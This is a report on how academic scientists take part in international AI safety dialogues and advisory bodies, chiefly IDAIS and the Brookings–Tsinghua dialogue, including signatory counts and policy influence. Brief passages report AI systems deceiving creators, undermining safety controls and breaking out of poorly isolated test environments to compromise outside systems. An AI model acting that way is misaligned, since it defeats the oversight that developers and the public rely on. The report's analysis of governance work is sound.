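# Academic scientists in international AI safety dialogues and advisory bodies

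## What the dialogues and advisory bodies are, and who counts as an academic scientist

International AI safety dialogues are meetings where researchers and other specialists from several countries discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and ways to reduce them. Advisory bodies on AI are groups of experts that governments or international organisations ask to assess the evidence and report back. "AI safety" covers technical work to make advanced systems reliable and harmless, as well as the rules and institutions around their development.

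Nearly all of this activity dates from 2023 or later, and six cases show its main forms. Two are series of unofficial meetings: the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and a dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. The others are the government AI summits (with a related research conference in Singapore), the International AI Safety Report, a scientific panel of the United Nations, and the expert bodies of the European Union. University researchers take part in all six. Their number depends a good deal on who counts them and how, so the terms need defining first.

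### Tracks, rules and kinds of meeting

Diplomats classify international talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments and use formal channels, which the U.S. State Department's *Formal diplomacy* lists as written documents, meetings, summits and diplomatic visits. The obvious AI example is the official contact between the United States and China, which began at Woodside, California, in 2023. A large American delegation went to Switzerland in 2024 with high hopes. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. In November 2024, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Little more happened until May 2026, when, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges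 US to work with China to promote AI governance*, both sides confirmed plans for an intergovernmental dialogue.

The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term "Track II" in 1981 for unofficial contact between members of hostile groups or nations. People now apply it to most meetings whose participants do not represent their governments. In March 2024, for instance, Western and Chinese AI scientists met in Beijing to discuss "red lines", meaning limits that AI should not cross. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) cites that meeting as evidence that scientists can keep talking while their governments compete.

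In Track 1.5 talks, some serving officials take part in a personal capacity alongside people from outside government. Chatham House, a London policy institute, held a roundtable close to this format in June 2024, where regulators and political decision-makers discussed AI safety with people from industry, civil society and research.

Jennifer Staats of the United States Institute of Peace explains that Track 1.5 lets officials test an idea before it enters the policy process, and keeps communication open if official talks break down. Track II participants can be even franker, and the same group may build trust over years. She adds that both formats need some connection to formal policymaking, because someone has to carry the ideas to an official who can use them.

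The tracks are less separate than their numbering suggests. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expected Chinese participants in Track II meetings to have closer government connections than Americans, because the Chinese state has more influence over its universities and companies. They saw this as no reason to exclude anyone, but thought it might limit what Chinese participants can say and affect how others interpret their words. "Track II" therefore describes the capacity in which people speak and does not guarantee that they are independent of government.

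The same guide recommends that organisers adopt the Chatham House Rule. Under this rule, which Chatham House devised, people may use what they hear at a meeting but may not disclose who said it, who else was there, or which organisations any of them came from. An "off the record" meeting is stricter. The Rule makes it hard to count the scientists who took part. The only public record of a dialogue may be the consensus statement that participants sign at the end, and some signatories may not have attended. Guest and colleagues also acknowledge this drawback and suggest publishing only some of the names as a compromise. They cite Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of recombinant DNA and believed that inviting journalists had made its recommendations more legitimate.

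How long an arrangement lasts is separate from its track. A one-off convening, such as the Singapore conference of April 2025, is a single meeting with no fixed membership afterwards, even if similar meetings follow. A recurring dialogue, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has the same organisers and some of the same participants each time, but no official mandate. Organisers of a series must decide how many newcomers to bring in. Guest and colleagues point out that high turnover lets more people meet, while repeated contact among the same people builds stronger ties.

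A standing advisory body has a mandate, named members, terms of office and regular output. The UN panel is the clearest case. Before it existed, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described a similar body in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI that would establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced systems. They expected it to struggle with limited research and attempts to politicise its work. The International AI Safety Report is harder to classify. It has government backing and regular editions, but its institutional home was still undecided when the interim version came out at the Seoul summit in May 2024, as Chatham House noted that summer.

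### Counting academic scientists

Here, an academic scientist is a researcher whose main employer is a university or public research institute. This definition is harder to apply to specific people than it sounds.

The paper by Ho and colleagues has between one and seven academic scientists among its eleven authors, depending on how the term is defined. Four authors give Google DeepMind or OpenAI as their affiliation, and seven give a university or a university centre. One of the seven, Gillian Hadfield, lists the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and work for OpenAI as an independent contractor, and excluding her leaves six. Most of the six are political scientists. If "scientist" means "computer scientist", only Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal qualifies, and perhaps Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who appears under Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

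Most of the people who are hard to classify fall into three groups. The first is emeritus professors, who have a university title but usually no university salary. Geoffrey Hinton, for years a Toronto professor who also worked part-time for Google, left the company in 2023 and kept his emeritus title, so he could be counted as an academic or as an independent figure. The second is professors who work part-time for an AI company, whose dual role is hidden when a participant list gives only one affiliation per person. The third is policy scholars based at universities. Sun Chenghao, whom TAG24 quotes on the US–China talks, is a senior fellow at a Tsinghua University centre for security studies. Kyle Chan and Melanie Sisson, whom VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes on the same subject, appear to have similar jobs at Brookings, which is a think tank rather than a university.

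In all six cases, a person's main employer determines whether they count as an academic. This report counts emeritus professors under their university unless another organisation has become their main employer. It records a second post at a company, campaign group or government body as a dual affiliation, and lists academics who also hold a company post separately. It also separates computer scientists from social scientists and lawyers. Under these rules, the eleven authors are six academics without a company post (one or two of them computer scientists), one academic with a company link, and four company researchers. Sun is an academic social scientist, and the Brookings fellows are not academics.

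The rule works less well for China. Guest and colleagues describe the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as a publicly funded, quasi-government organisation that was among the leading developers of frontier models in 2023. Its staff count as academic scientists because their employer is a public institute, but in the United States most people who do such work are employed by companies. Comparisons between Chinese and American delegations will therefore tend to overstate the difference in academic share.

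### Two ideas about expert advice

Political scientists have an influential explanation for why governments would listen to scientists, based on the idea of an "epistemic community". Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992), which opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined this as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project.

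In Haas's account, politicians who face an unfamiliar problem, often after a shock, may not know what is in their own country's interest. They turn to specialists, who interpret how the problem works and what different actions would lead to. If members of the community then gain posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view can outlast the crisis. Haas accepted that leaders also seek advice to justify what they already want to do, or to have someone to blame later, and that the distribution of power between states limits what any such network can achieve.

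Haas distinguished epistemic communities from disciplines and interest groups. Members of a discipline share methods and a body of knowledge but no particular political commitment, while interest groups share a cause but not a set of beliefs about cause and effect. In the politics of whaling, the scientists who studied whales differed in this respect from both the industry's managers and the environmental lobby. By Haas's test, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if the evidence went against their causal beliefs, whereas a lobby would carry on.

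By that standard, AI researchers as a whole are a discipline. Those who agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, agree roughly on how, and want the same safeguards may be an epistemic community, or the beginnings of one. Guest and colleagues hope that dialogues will foster such networks, and cite nuclear arms control as a precedent. They also advise organisers to choose participants who are keen to work on AI safety, which makes it hard to tell whether a meeting led participants to agree or they agreed already.

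Revisiting Haas's work in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Mai'a Cross (2013) objected that researchers had wrongly narrowed the idea to scientists. Diplomats or religious leaders can form such a community too, so the definition of "academic scientist" should not be used to decide who has influence. She also hypothesized that a community's influence grows with its internal cohesion, in which case it matters whether the same people keep meeting.

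The other idea concerns the advice itself. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), Cash, Clark and colleagues argued that efforts to put science to use are more likely to work when the information is credible, relevant (their word is "salient") and legitimate. In an earlier working paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), the same group explained the three with a simple example. When one scientist advises one decision maker, the advice has to be relevant, meaning that it bears on a choice the decision maker actually faces. If a second scientist disagrees, the decision maker also has to judge credibility, or whose account is technically sound. If there are more decision makers with different interests, each will also judge legitimacy, or whether the process was fair and took their concerns seriously.

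Advice that is too weak on any one of these qualities tends to fail, even if it is strong on the others. The intended users of the Global Biodiversity Assessment largely ignored it because it did not address their questions. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), participants from developing countries complained that too few of their own scientists took part. The qualities can also conflict, since involving officials helps scientists ask useful questions but can make the answers look political.

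The failed talks in Switzerland fit the scheme fairly well, although the participants were officials. American concerns struck the Chinese side as "academic", which can be read as remote from the matter at hand or, just as well, as lacking credibility. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits as a trap, which is a problem of legitimacy. The ambiguity of "academic" points to a difficulty with the whole test, because the three qualities are judgements by an audience. Concluding that a report lacked one of them because a government ignored it explains nothing. The test is most useful where there is separate evidence of what the audience thought. Cash and colleagues also drew their evidence from water management, farming, climate forecasting and fisheries, where the underlying science moves more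 slowly than in AI.

### Timeline, 2019 to 2026

Guest and colleagues looked in 2023 for earlier events that resembled AI safety dialogues and chose three: the Cold War Pugwash conferences on nuclear arms, Asilomar, and a series of cross-cultural workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019. The oldest of the six cases dates from that same year.

| Date | Event | Form |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Brookings and Tsinghua begin their dialogue on AI and national security | Recurring dialogue |
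| October 2023 | First International Dialogue on AI Safety, in England | Recurring dialogue |
| November 2023 | First government AI summit, at Bletchley Park, England | One-off convening |
| March 2024 | Second International Dialogue, in Beijing | Recurring dialogue |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit; interim version of the International AI Safety Report | One-off convening; government-backed report |
| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force and provides for a scientific panel | Standing advisory body, on paper |
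| September 2024 | UN members commit to a scientific panel in the Global Digital Compact; third International Dialogue, in Venice | Standing advisory body, planned; recurring dialogue |
| January–February 2025 | First full International AI Safety Report; Paris summit | Government-backed report; one-off convening |
| April 2025 | Singapore conference on AI safety research | One-off convening |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI; International Dialogue in Shanghai | Expert-drafted code; recurring dialogue |
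| August 2025 | UN General Assembly sets the terms of its panel | Standing advisory body |
| February 2026 | Second International AI Safety Report; New Delhi summit; UN General Assembly appoints its panel | Government-backed report; one-off convening; standing advisory body |

Official diplomacy followed the unofficial meetings in late 2026. VOA reported that after a summit in September, Washington and Beijing agreed to continue their talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous incidents. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of the dialogue as established, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

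## The International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023 to 2026

Four professors started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Yao heads Tsinghua University's College of AI. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Ya-Qin Zhang was president of the Chinese internet company Baidu before he founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. They gathered colleagues at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the first government AI summit. The group has since met in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, and every meeting has produced a consensus statement.

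The Safe AI Forum, a small non-profit, organises the dialogues. The press release for the first meeting, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, came from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. It listed Fynn Heide as press contact, at an address belonging to FAR.AI, a research non-profit. Heide and Conor McGurk later founded the Safe AI Forum as a project hosted legally and financially by FAR.AI. It had become independent by May 2025, when FAR.AI published *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). According to Safe AI Forum's *Our mission*, the forum also does research on AI governance, advises other non-profits and runs workshops. It takes on junior researchers as well, and *Safe AI Forum*, a page by the research training programme MATS, offers them projects on possible US–China agreements and how to verify them.

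### The 2023 guide for organisers

The guide by Guest and colleagues is the closest thing to a written rationale for the series. Heide was its third author, and it appeared on 31 October 2023, the date the IDAIS website gives for the Ditchley meeting. It covers safety dialogues in general, so it does not bind the series.

Its advice rests on published accounts of comparable events, handbooks on Track II diplomacy, and the authors' experience of AI governance. The authors acknowledge that they did not search the literature systematically, that the handbooks mostly deal with violent conflict, often between groups inside one country, and that they had little experience of safety dialogues themselves. The advice is therefore informed opinion, and nobody had tested it on a meeting about AI.

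The guide describes a meeting, mainly of technical people from at least the United States and China, about AI systems that do not act as their makers intended. It suggests choosing participants who understand how hard the problem is, can look beyond their governments' official positions, have a reputation for honesty, and are well connected to the groups the dialogue is meant to influence. It also suggests inviting people from other countries, so that the meeting looks less like a contest between two powers. But most other countries with strong AI research are American allies, and too many of their scientists could make the meeting seem tilted against China.

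IDAIS follows the guide's compromise on publicity. It publishes the names of those who sign and a few of those who attend, but does not attribute remarks from the sessions. Full secrecy would protect participants from political attack, but they would get no credit for taking part.

Guest and colleagues also thought a dialogue could do harm. They said they had repeatedly seen people hear that AI may become immensely powerful and conclude that their own side should get it first. Scientists who meet counterparts from a rival country may lose influence at home, particularly if officials think they are conducting foreign policy without permission. Technical talk could also spread knowledge of how to build stronger systems. Guest and colleagues considered this danger small, since researchers who want to share such knowledge can publish it, but they still suggested keeping discussion conceptual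 and perhaps leaving out people who work on the most advanced systems.

IDAIS has followed some of this advice. FAR.AI's page on the series, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, states that the Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs. The guide had warned that the Pugwash conferences lost credibility in the United States because Americans considered one of their donors sympathetic to communism. IDAIS did not follow the guide's preference for neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland, and has met twice in England, twice in China and once in Italy. It has also invited people from companies that build advanced models.

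### From red lines to damage control

The meetings in Beijing and Venice followed a similar plan. On the first day, scientists held technical and policy sessions and agreed on a statement. The Venice sessions covered early warning thresholds, government AI safety institutes, verification and international governance. On the second day, the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and company heads in Beijing, and to a group of policymakers and Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, in Venice. Officials and technology executives also joined the end of the Shanghai meeting. The drafting is therefore mostly Track II, while the presentations that follow are closer to Track 1.5.

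A day is very little time to agree on a text from scratch. Guest and colleagues expected that organisers might bring proposals, provided that participants could still shape the outcome. They suggested options including licences for the largest training runs, safety tests before release, outside audits and a register of large clusters of AI chips. Several of these ideas already had wide support among Western specialists. In a survey of 51 experts that the guide cites, 98% agreed with each of the five most popular safety practices for AI companies, but the respondents seem to have come only from the West. Guest and colleagues therefore wanted to use dialogues to find out whether Chinese experts agreed. The IDAIS statements can be read in this light, because they contained few new ideas but were signed by Chinese scientists.

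The Ditchley statement said in general terms that coordinated action on safety research and governance was "critical" to prevent uncontrolled development from posing unacceptable risks to humanity.

The Beijing dialogue, held on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced a more specific statement. The signatories proposed a ban on developing systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, or deceive their creators. They also wanted to prohibit systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. These proposals are the "red lines" for which the series is best known. The organisers reported that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" the next day, but the officials' own account of the conversation would be stronger evidence.

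The third meeting, in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024, turned to enforcement. IT-Online's *Scientists call for global AI action to avert catastrophe* (2024) describes its three proposals. First, national AI safety authorities would make emergency agreements covering model registration, incident reports, "tripwires" and contingency plans. Second, a developer whose model exceeded a set level of capability would have to present a safety case before release, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. Independent auditors would check the safety case, and monitoring would continue after release. The third proposal was for research into methods that would let a state verify what a developer or another state claims about its AI. Without such methods, the other two proposals depend on trust, and there is little of it between the United States and China.

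Compliance would also need an incentive. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces a passage suggesting that countries could make access to their markets conditional on meeting global standards. The article appeared in Noema, the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting. Al-Sibai, in *Leading AI Scientists Warn AI Could Escape Control at Any Moment*, found the statement strong on remedies but vague about what the risks were and how they would arise. This is a fair complaint about the Venice text read alone, but its safety cases were supposed to show that a system would not cross red lines such as those from Beijing, which are fairly concrete.

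When they met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, the signatories thought that one of the dangers had arrived. Their statement said that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave case studies. Sixteen months earlier, the Beijing statement had called for a ban on systems that could deceive their creators, and many of the same people were now discussing how to detect and correct deception in systems already on the market. The Shanghai statement asked governments to require safety evaluations before release and monitoring before and after it. It also proposed global red lines that outsiders could verify, with an international body to coordinate standards, and research into systems that are safe by design.

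The London declaration went further in this direction. The Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted the meeting at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026. The full text appears in Chinese and English in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a news item of 27 May whose title refers to preventing large-scale harm from AI-driven attacks. The declaration predicts that, on current trends, "non-state actors with minimal capacity" will gain some state-level means of cyberattack within a year. It says some damage is now likely because preparation has lagged.

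The declaration's measures against cyberattack are meant to buy time, on the assumption that dangerous capabilities exist. Developers would give trusted defenders early access to models so they can fix weaknesses before a wider release, and would check the identity of people who use the most capable models. Governments and developers would agree on thresholds that trigger testing and delay, and write them into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Delay matters most for open-weight models because anyone can download their files and nobody can recall them afterwards. The declaration also calls on the leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models and to share warnings of attacks across borders.

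The text is less definite about biology. It cites controlled studies in which AI gave people substantially more help with virology protocols than the internet alone, but its evidence that AI helps with laboratory work dates from mid-2025 and covers only some steps. It recommends removing the most dangerous biological information from the training data of open-weight models, and describes this as a way to slow the spread of knowledge rather than a lasting solution. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen customers' orders. Tests of AI's biological capabilities would follow the tiered model of laboratory biosafety levels, so that AI companies do not make the important judgements alone.

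Guest and colleagues had advised organisers to avoid military uses of AI, including cyberattacks, because national security makes people think about winning. The London group shrewdly wrote about criminals, terrorists and lone individuals, which let it discuss cyberattacks as a threat that China and the United States share. As a result, the declaration offers little on attacks by states themselves. Its one-year forecast will also be hard to score, because "certain" state-level capabilities and "minimal" capacity could cover a wide range of outcomes.

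### Who signed

The organisers have published two slightly different lists of signatories. The IDAIS website lists 19, 24, 31 and 32 names for the first four meetings, and FAR.AI's page lists 20, 25 and 33 for the first three. The extra names on FAR.AI's page are McGurk at Ditchley and Beijing, and Ya-Qin Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song in Venice. Zhang's absence from the IDAIS list looks like an oversight, because the organisers' release, EIN Presswire's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), names him among the scientists who met in Venice. The table counts everyone who appears on either list.

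| | Ditchley 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 20 | 25 | 33 | 32 |
| Academic scientists without a company post | 13 (65%) | 16 (64%) | 17 (52%) | 18 (56%) |
| Of these, specialists in policy, law or philosophy | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Of these, PhD students, assistant professors and research scientists | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| People with both a university and a company post | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
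| Staff of FAR.AI or the Safe AI Forum | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Signatories from China | 4 (20%) | 13 (52%) | 12 (36%) | 15 (47%) |
| Signatories who had signed before | – | 12 (48%) | 19 (58%) | 21 (66%) |

These figures are based on the posts printed in the lists, which are not always the ones people held at the time. Geoffrey Hinton appears on the Beijing list as a Nobel laureate, although he won the prize seven months after the meeting. Gillian Hadfield appears there under Johns Hopkins University, but under Toronto in the organisers' account of the same event. The lists also omit her contract work for OpenAI, so the row for company posts is a minimum. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, is listed without an affiliation and counts here as Chinese but not as an academic.

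Academic scientists made up a majority of the signatories at every dialogue. The majority was narrow in Venice and Shanghai, partly because the organisers' staff sign alongside their guests. Excluding those staff, the academic share ranges from 61% in Venice to 76% at Ditchley. The other newcomers were mostly people from policy institutes, standards bodies and companies, and they included an official from Singapore's media and technology regulator.

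The share of signatories from China depends heavily on where the group meets. Whether the Chinese signatories are more academic than the others depends on how "academic scientist" is defined. In Shanghai, ten of the 15 Chinese signatories count as academic scientists, compared with eight of the other 17. Three of those ten work at public research institutes, and if only university posts counted, the share would be 47% in both groups.

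Chinese AI companies are better represented among the signatories than Western ones. People from Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun, which all develop large models in China, have signed at least one statement. The Western signatories include Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who also has a post at New York University. xAI's only link is its adviser Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. Nobody has signed as an employee of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

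These 110 signatures came from 58 people, half of whom signed only once. Seven signed all four statements: Yao, Bengio, Russell, Zhang, Hadfield, Heide and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI. (The IDAIS list alone shows six, because Zhang's name is missing from its Venice entry.) Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that the four founders signed again in London. The series has a small permanent core, and the share of repeat signatories rose at each meeting through Shanghai, so IDAIS has moved towards deepening existing ties rather than making new contacts.

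The lists of signatories are only a rough guide to who attended. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai meeting but is not listed as a signatory. Some of the best-known signatories probably also endorsed a text they had not helped to draft in person, since organisers rarely leave a Turing Award winner out of their accounts. The organisers' account of the Shanghai meeting names Hinton, Yao and Russell among the prominent participants but omits Bengio, who signed. Their Venice release omits Hinton, who also signed, although IT-Online reports that he took part.

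### A small, senior and like-minded group

The signatory lists support the objection that the group is small, consists mostly of eminent people, and chooses its own members. Only one signatory, Xin Chen of ETH Zurich, is a PhD student, and none is a postdoctoral researcher. No signatory lists an affiliation in Africa, Latin America or India. The younger scientists are mostly Chinese, and several work at the institutes that hosted the Shanghai meeting.

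The guide suggests why organisers might want it this way. A dialogue with no official mandate depends on its participants for authority, and Guest and colleagues expected most of its influence to come from private conversations between participants and their own institutions. A doctoral student, unlike a dean or a former minister, usually cannot have such conversations. Small groups also reach agreement more easily.

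This is a good defence of choosing senior participants, but a weaker defence of choosing like-minded ones. Under the guide, participants should have different views of each other's countries, but they need not differ on whether advanced AI is dangerous, and people who already want to improve safety are preferred. Many signatories had also agreed in print elsewhere. In May 2024, the University of Oxford (2024) announced a joint paper by Zhang, Song, Hadfield, the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan and others that warned world leaders about AI risks. Gao Qiqi, another co-author, first signed an IDAIS statement fourteen months later, in Shanghai.

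One missing dissenter is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but signed none of the first four IDAIS statements. In CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, he attributes recent AI security incidents mainly to engineering failures. A government can usefully learn from an IDAIS "consensus" that eminent scientists in China and the West share a set of worries, but it learns very little about how many other scientists share them.

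### What happened to the red lines

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says that the dialogues' Ditchley and Beijing statements have "informed" later official negotiations. This is a strong claim, and most of the evidence for it is weaker than a negotiator's recollection of using the statements or a draft that borrows from them.

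The best case is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that a coalition launched in September 2025, just before the UN General Assembly's high-level week. The organisers wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do. CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* lists Hinton and Bengio among the signatories. The Verge Today names the French Center for AI Safety, the Future Society and UC Berkeley, Russell's university, as the campaign's leaders. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* includes a researcher from the Oxford Martin initiative. That initiative co-hosted the London dialogue, and its director, Robert Trager, has signed three IDAIS statements.

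The Beijing statement and the Global Call share people and institutions as well as the phrase "red lines". The dialogues plausibly helped make it the preferred term among safety advocates. But the same people could have launched the same campaign without going to Beijing, and even if the dialogues did influence the campaign, that wouldn't show that they influenced government decisions.

AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the Venice statement as "enacted" on 8 September 2024 (*Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, 2024). "Enacted" is the database's term, and only the signatories adopted the statement.

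Chinese policy resembles the IDAIS statements in places, but the dialogues may not be the reason. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American research institute that works on AI risk, quotes a 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for early warning and emergency response systems. The Venice statement had asked for tripwires and contingency plans, and IDAIS participants had twice presented their conclusions to senior Chinese officials. But the same memo traces China's willingness to engage on AI governance back to at least 2017, six years before the Ditchley dialogue. The Chinese government may also have influenced the dialogues, since some Chinese signatories are close to it and could have brought official concerns into the statements.

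American policy matches the London declaration less well. The declaration called for a legal compact, but five months later six leading American technology companies signed a White House accord that, as CNA notes, is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement. In October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, replied with an open letter that called voluntary commitments insufficient. They asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, a request that resembles proposals in the Venice and Shanghai statements. By then, though, AI models had broken out of badly isolated test environments and compromised outside systems, and those incidents explain the letter's timing better than any earlier statement does.

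## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University began four years before IDAIS, and hardly any of its known members do AI research. It covers how governments and armed forces might use AI, including in weapons that select their own targets, and the risk that one side mistakes the other's accident for an attack. Tsinghua takes part through its Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a foreign-policy institute inside the university.

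At a public Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, recounted the dialogue's origins. In July 2019, after a session on AI governance at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum, people from Brookings asked Fu Ying for a US–China dialogue on AI and national security. Fu, a former vice foreign minister, chaired CISS and later signed an IDAIS statement. The dialogue first met in Beijing that October, and Fu led the early rounds with John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings. In *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, Fu and Allen (2020) named two other organisers, the Berggruen Institute, which later hosted IDAIS in Venice, and the Minderoo Foundation of the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest.

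Chris Meserole, who helped start the series at Brookings, said at the webinar that talk of an AI arms race had worried him. If neither rival can see what the other is building or why, each may build more than it wanted and end up in a conflict neither intended. He also thought nuclear non-proliferation norms had begun between the two leading powers and then spread, and he hoped AI norms would do the same.

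The teams had met 11 times by January 2025 and met again in Munich that February. They usually meet in third countries, though they met online during the pandemic. Xiao and Zhu (2024) write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the teams kept to two rounds a year even when relations were at their worst. Official contacts were less durable. In ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, a former American diplomat recalls that China suspended several military, law-enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022.

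### Who takes part

Most of the Chinese team are academics, but not in AI. Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) lists 17 members. Ten hold research or teaching posts at universities. Two more work at state foreign-policy institutes, and would also count as academics if those are considered public research institutes. Another two are retired senior colonels who used to work at the National Defense University. Only Liu Wei, who runs a human–computer interaction laboratory at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, has a listed post in a technical field. The list may be incomplete, as it ends by mentioning "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

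Judged by employer, this team has about the same share of academics as the IDAIS signatories. But most of the IDAIS academics are technical researchers, while most of those on the CISS list study international relations, strategy or law.

None of the American participants identified through public events is a working AI scientist. Colin Kahl, who was leading the delegation in January 2025, was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration and is a professor at Stanford. Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman are former officials. Jacquelyn Schneider runs a war-gaming programme at the Hoover Institution, also at Stanford. Meserole has since left Brookings to run the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build advanced models.

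The organisers probably have good reasons for this. The dialogue is about military decisions, and a former defence official knows more than a machine-learning professor about what a ministry could accept. Former officials can also call the people who now do their old jobs. Having fewer technical specialists may reduce the risk of leaks, which IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* discusses.

But the drawback of having no AI researcher on the panel was visible when the webinar turned to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human cognitive abilities, because nobody could test the speakers' claims. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar on the Chinese team, doubted that current methods would lead to AGI, partly because of his experience with AI tools. His colleague Dong Ting attributed the two countries' different expectations to Chinese empiricism and Western philosophy.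 Xiao added that Chinese scientists disagree fiercely about the question.

Schneider thought that the definition of AGI was partly an academic question, and that what matters in a crisis is whether leaders believe a system is good enough to make decisions for them. This is a fair argument for inviting people who understand leaders, but Lu also gave a reason to invite more technical people. He said that in cybersecurity talks, states accuse each other of breaking rules when nobody can verify compliance without the right technology, whereas AI safety is more technical and therefore offers more common ground.

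### Concordia AI's survey

Other dialogues have a similar mix of people. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI (2024) counted eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues focused on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. Only two, including IDAIS, were mainly about the safety and governance of the most advanced AI. Participants across the dialogues were mostly foreign-policy and military experts. There were fewer academic scientists, company representatives and specialists in fields such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, which Concordia considered a gap. It also put the number of unofficial dialogues on all subjects at more than 40 between the United States and China alone.

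The survey dates from May 2024 and could include only dialogues Concordia knew about, so it may have missed the most discreet ones. Its summary does not give the number of scientists.

AI has since come up in broader dialogues. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of the eighth round of a Track II dialogue on the digital economy, where former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry discussed AI, semiconductors and mobile networks. AI was also on the agenda when Chinese government agencies met American participants, including the Asia Society, for a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in August 2026, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

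### Memos, war games and glossaries

Brookings and Tsinghua published little about the dialogue in its first years. Meserole told the Brookings webinar that privacy took pressure off the talks, and that dinners and side conversations built personal ties, which helped when the meetings moved online during the pandemic.

Before the early rounds, each team sent the other memos explaining how it understood a topic. Meserole thought the most useful ones covered the ways AI systems fail. If American planners think their Chinese counterparts do not know about these failures, they may expect China to rush unsafe systems into service and feel pressure to do the same. Chinese planners may reason the same way about the Americans. A memo showing that the other side understands these failures weakens the argument for rushing.

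The teams then moved on to simulated crises. Xiao and Zhu list scenarios with lethal and non-lethal autonomous weapons, autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and large AI models that advise commanders in battle. Schneider wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and their different choices showed what each feared most. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team and tried to stop a mistake by an AI-enabled system from escalating.

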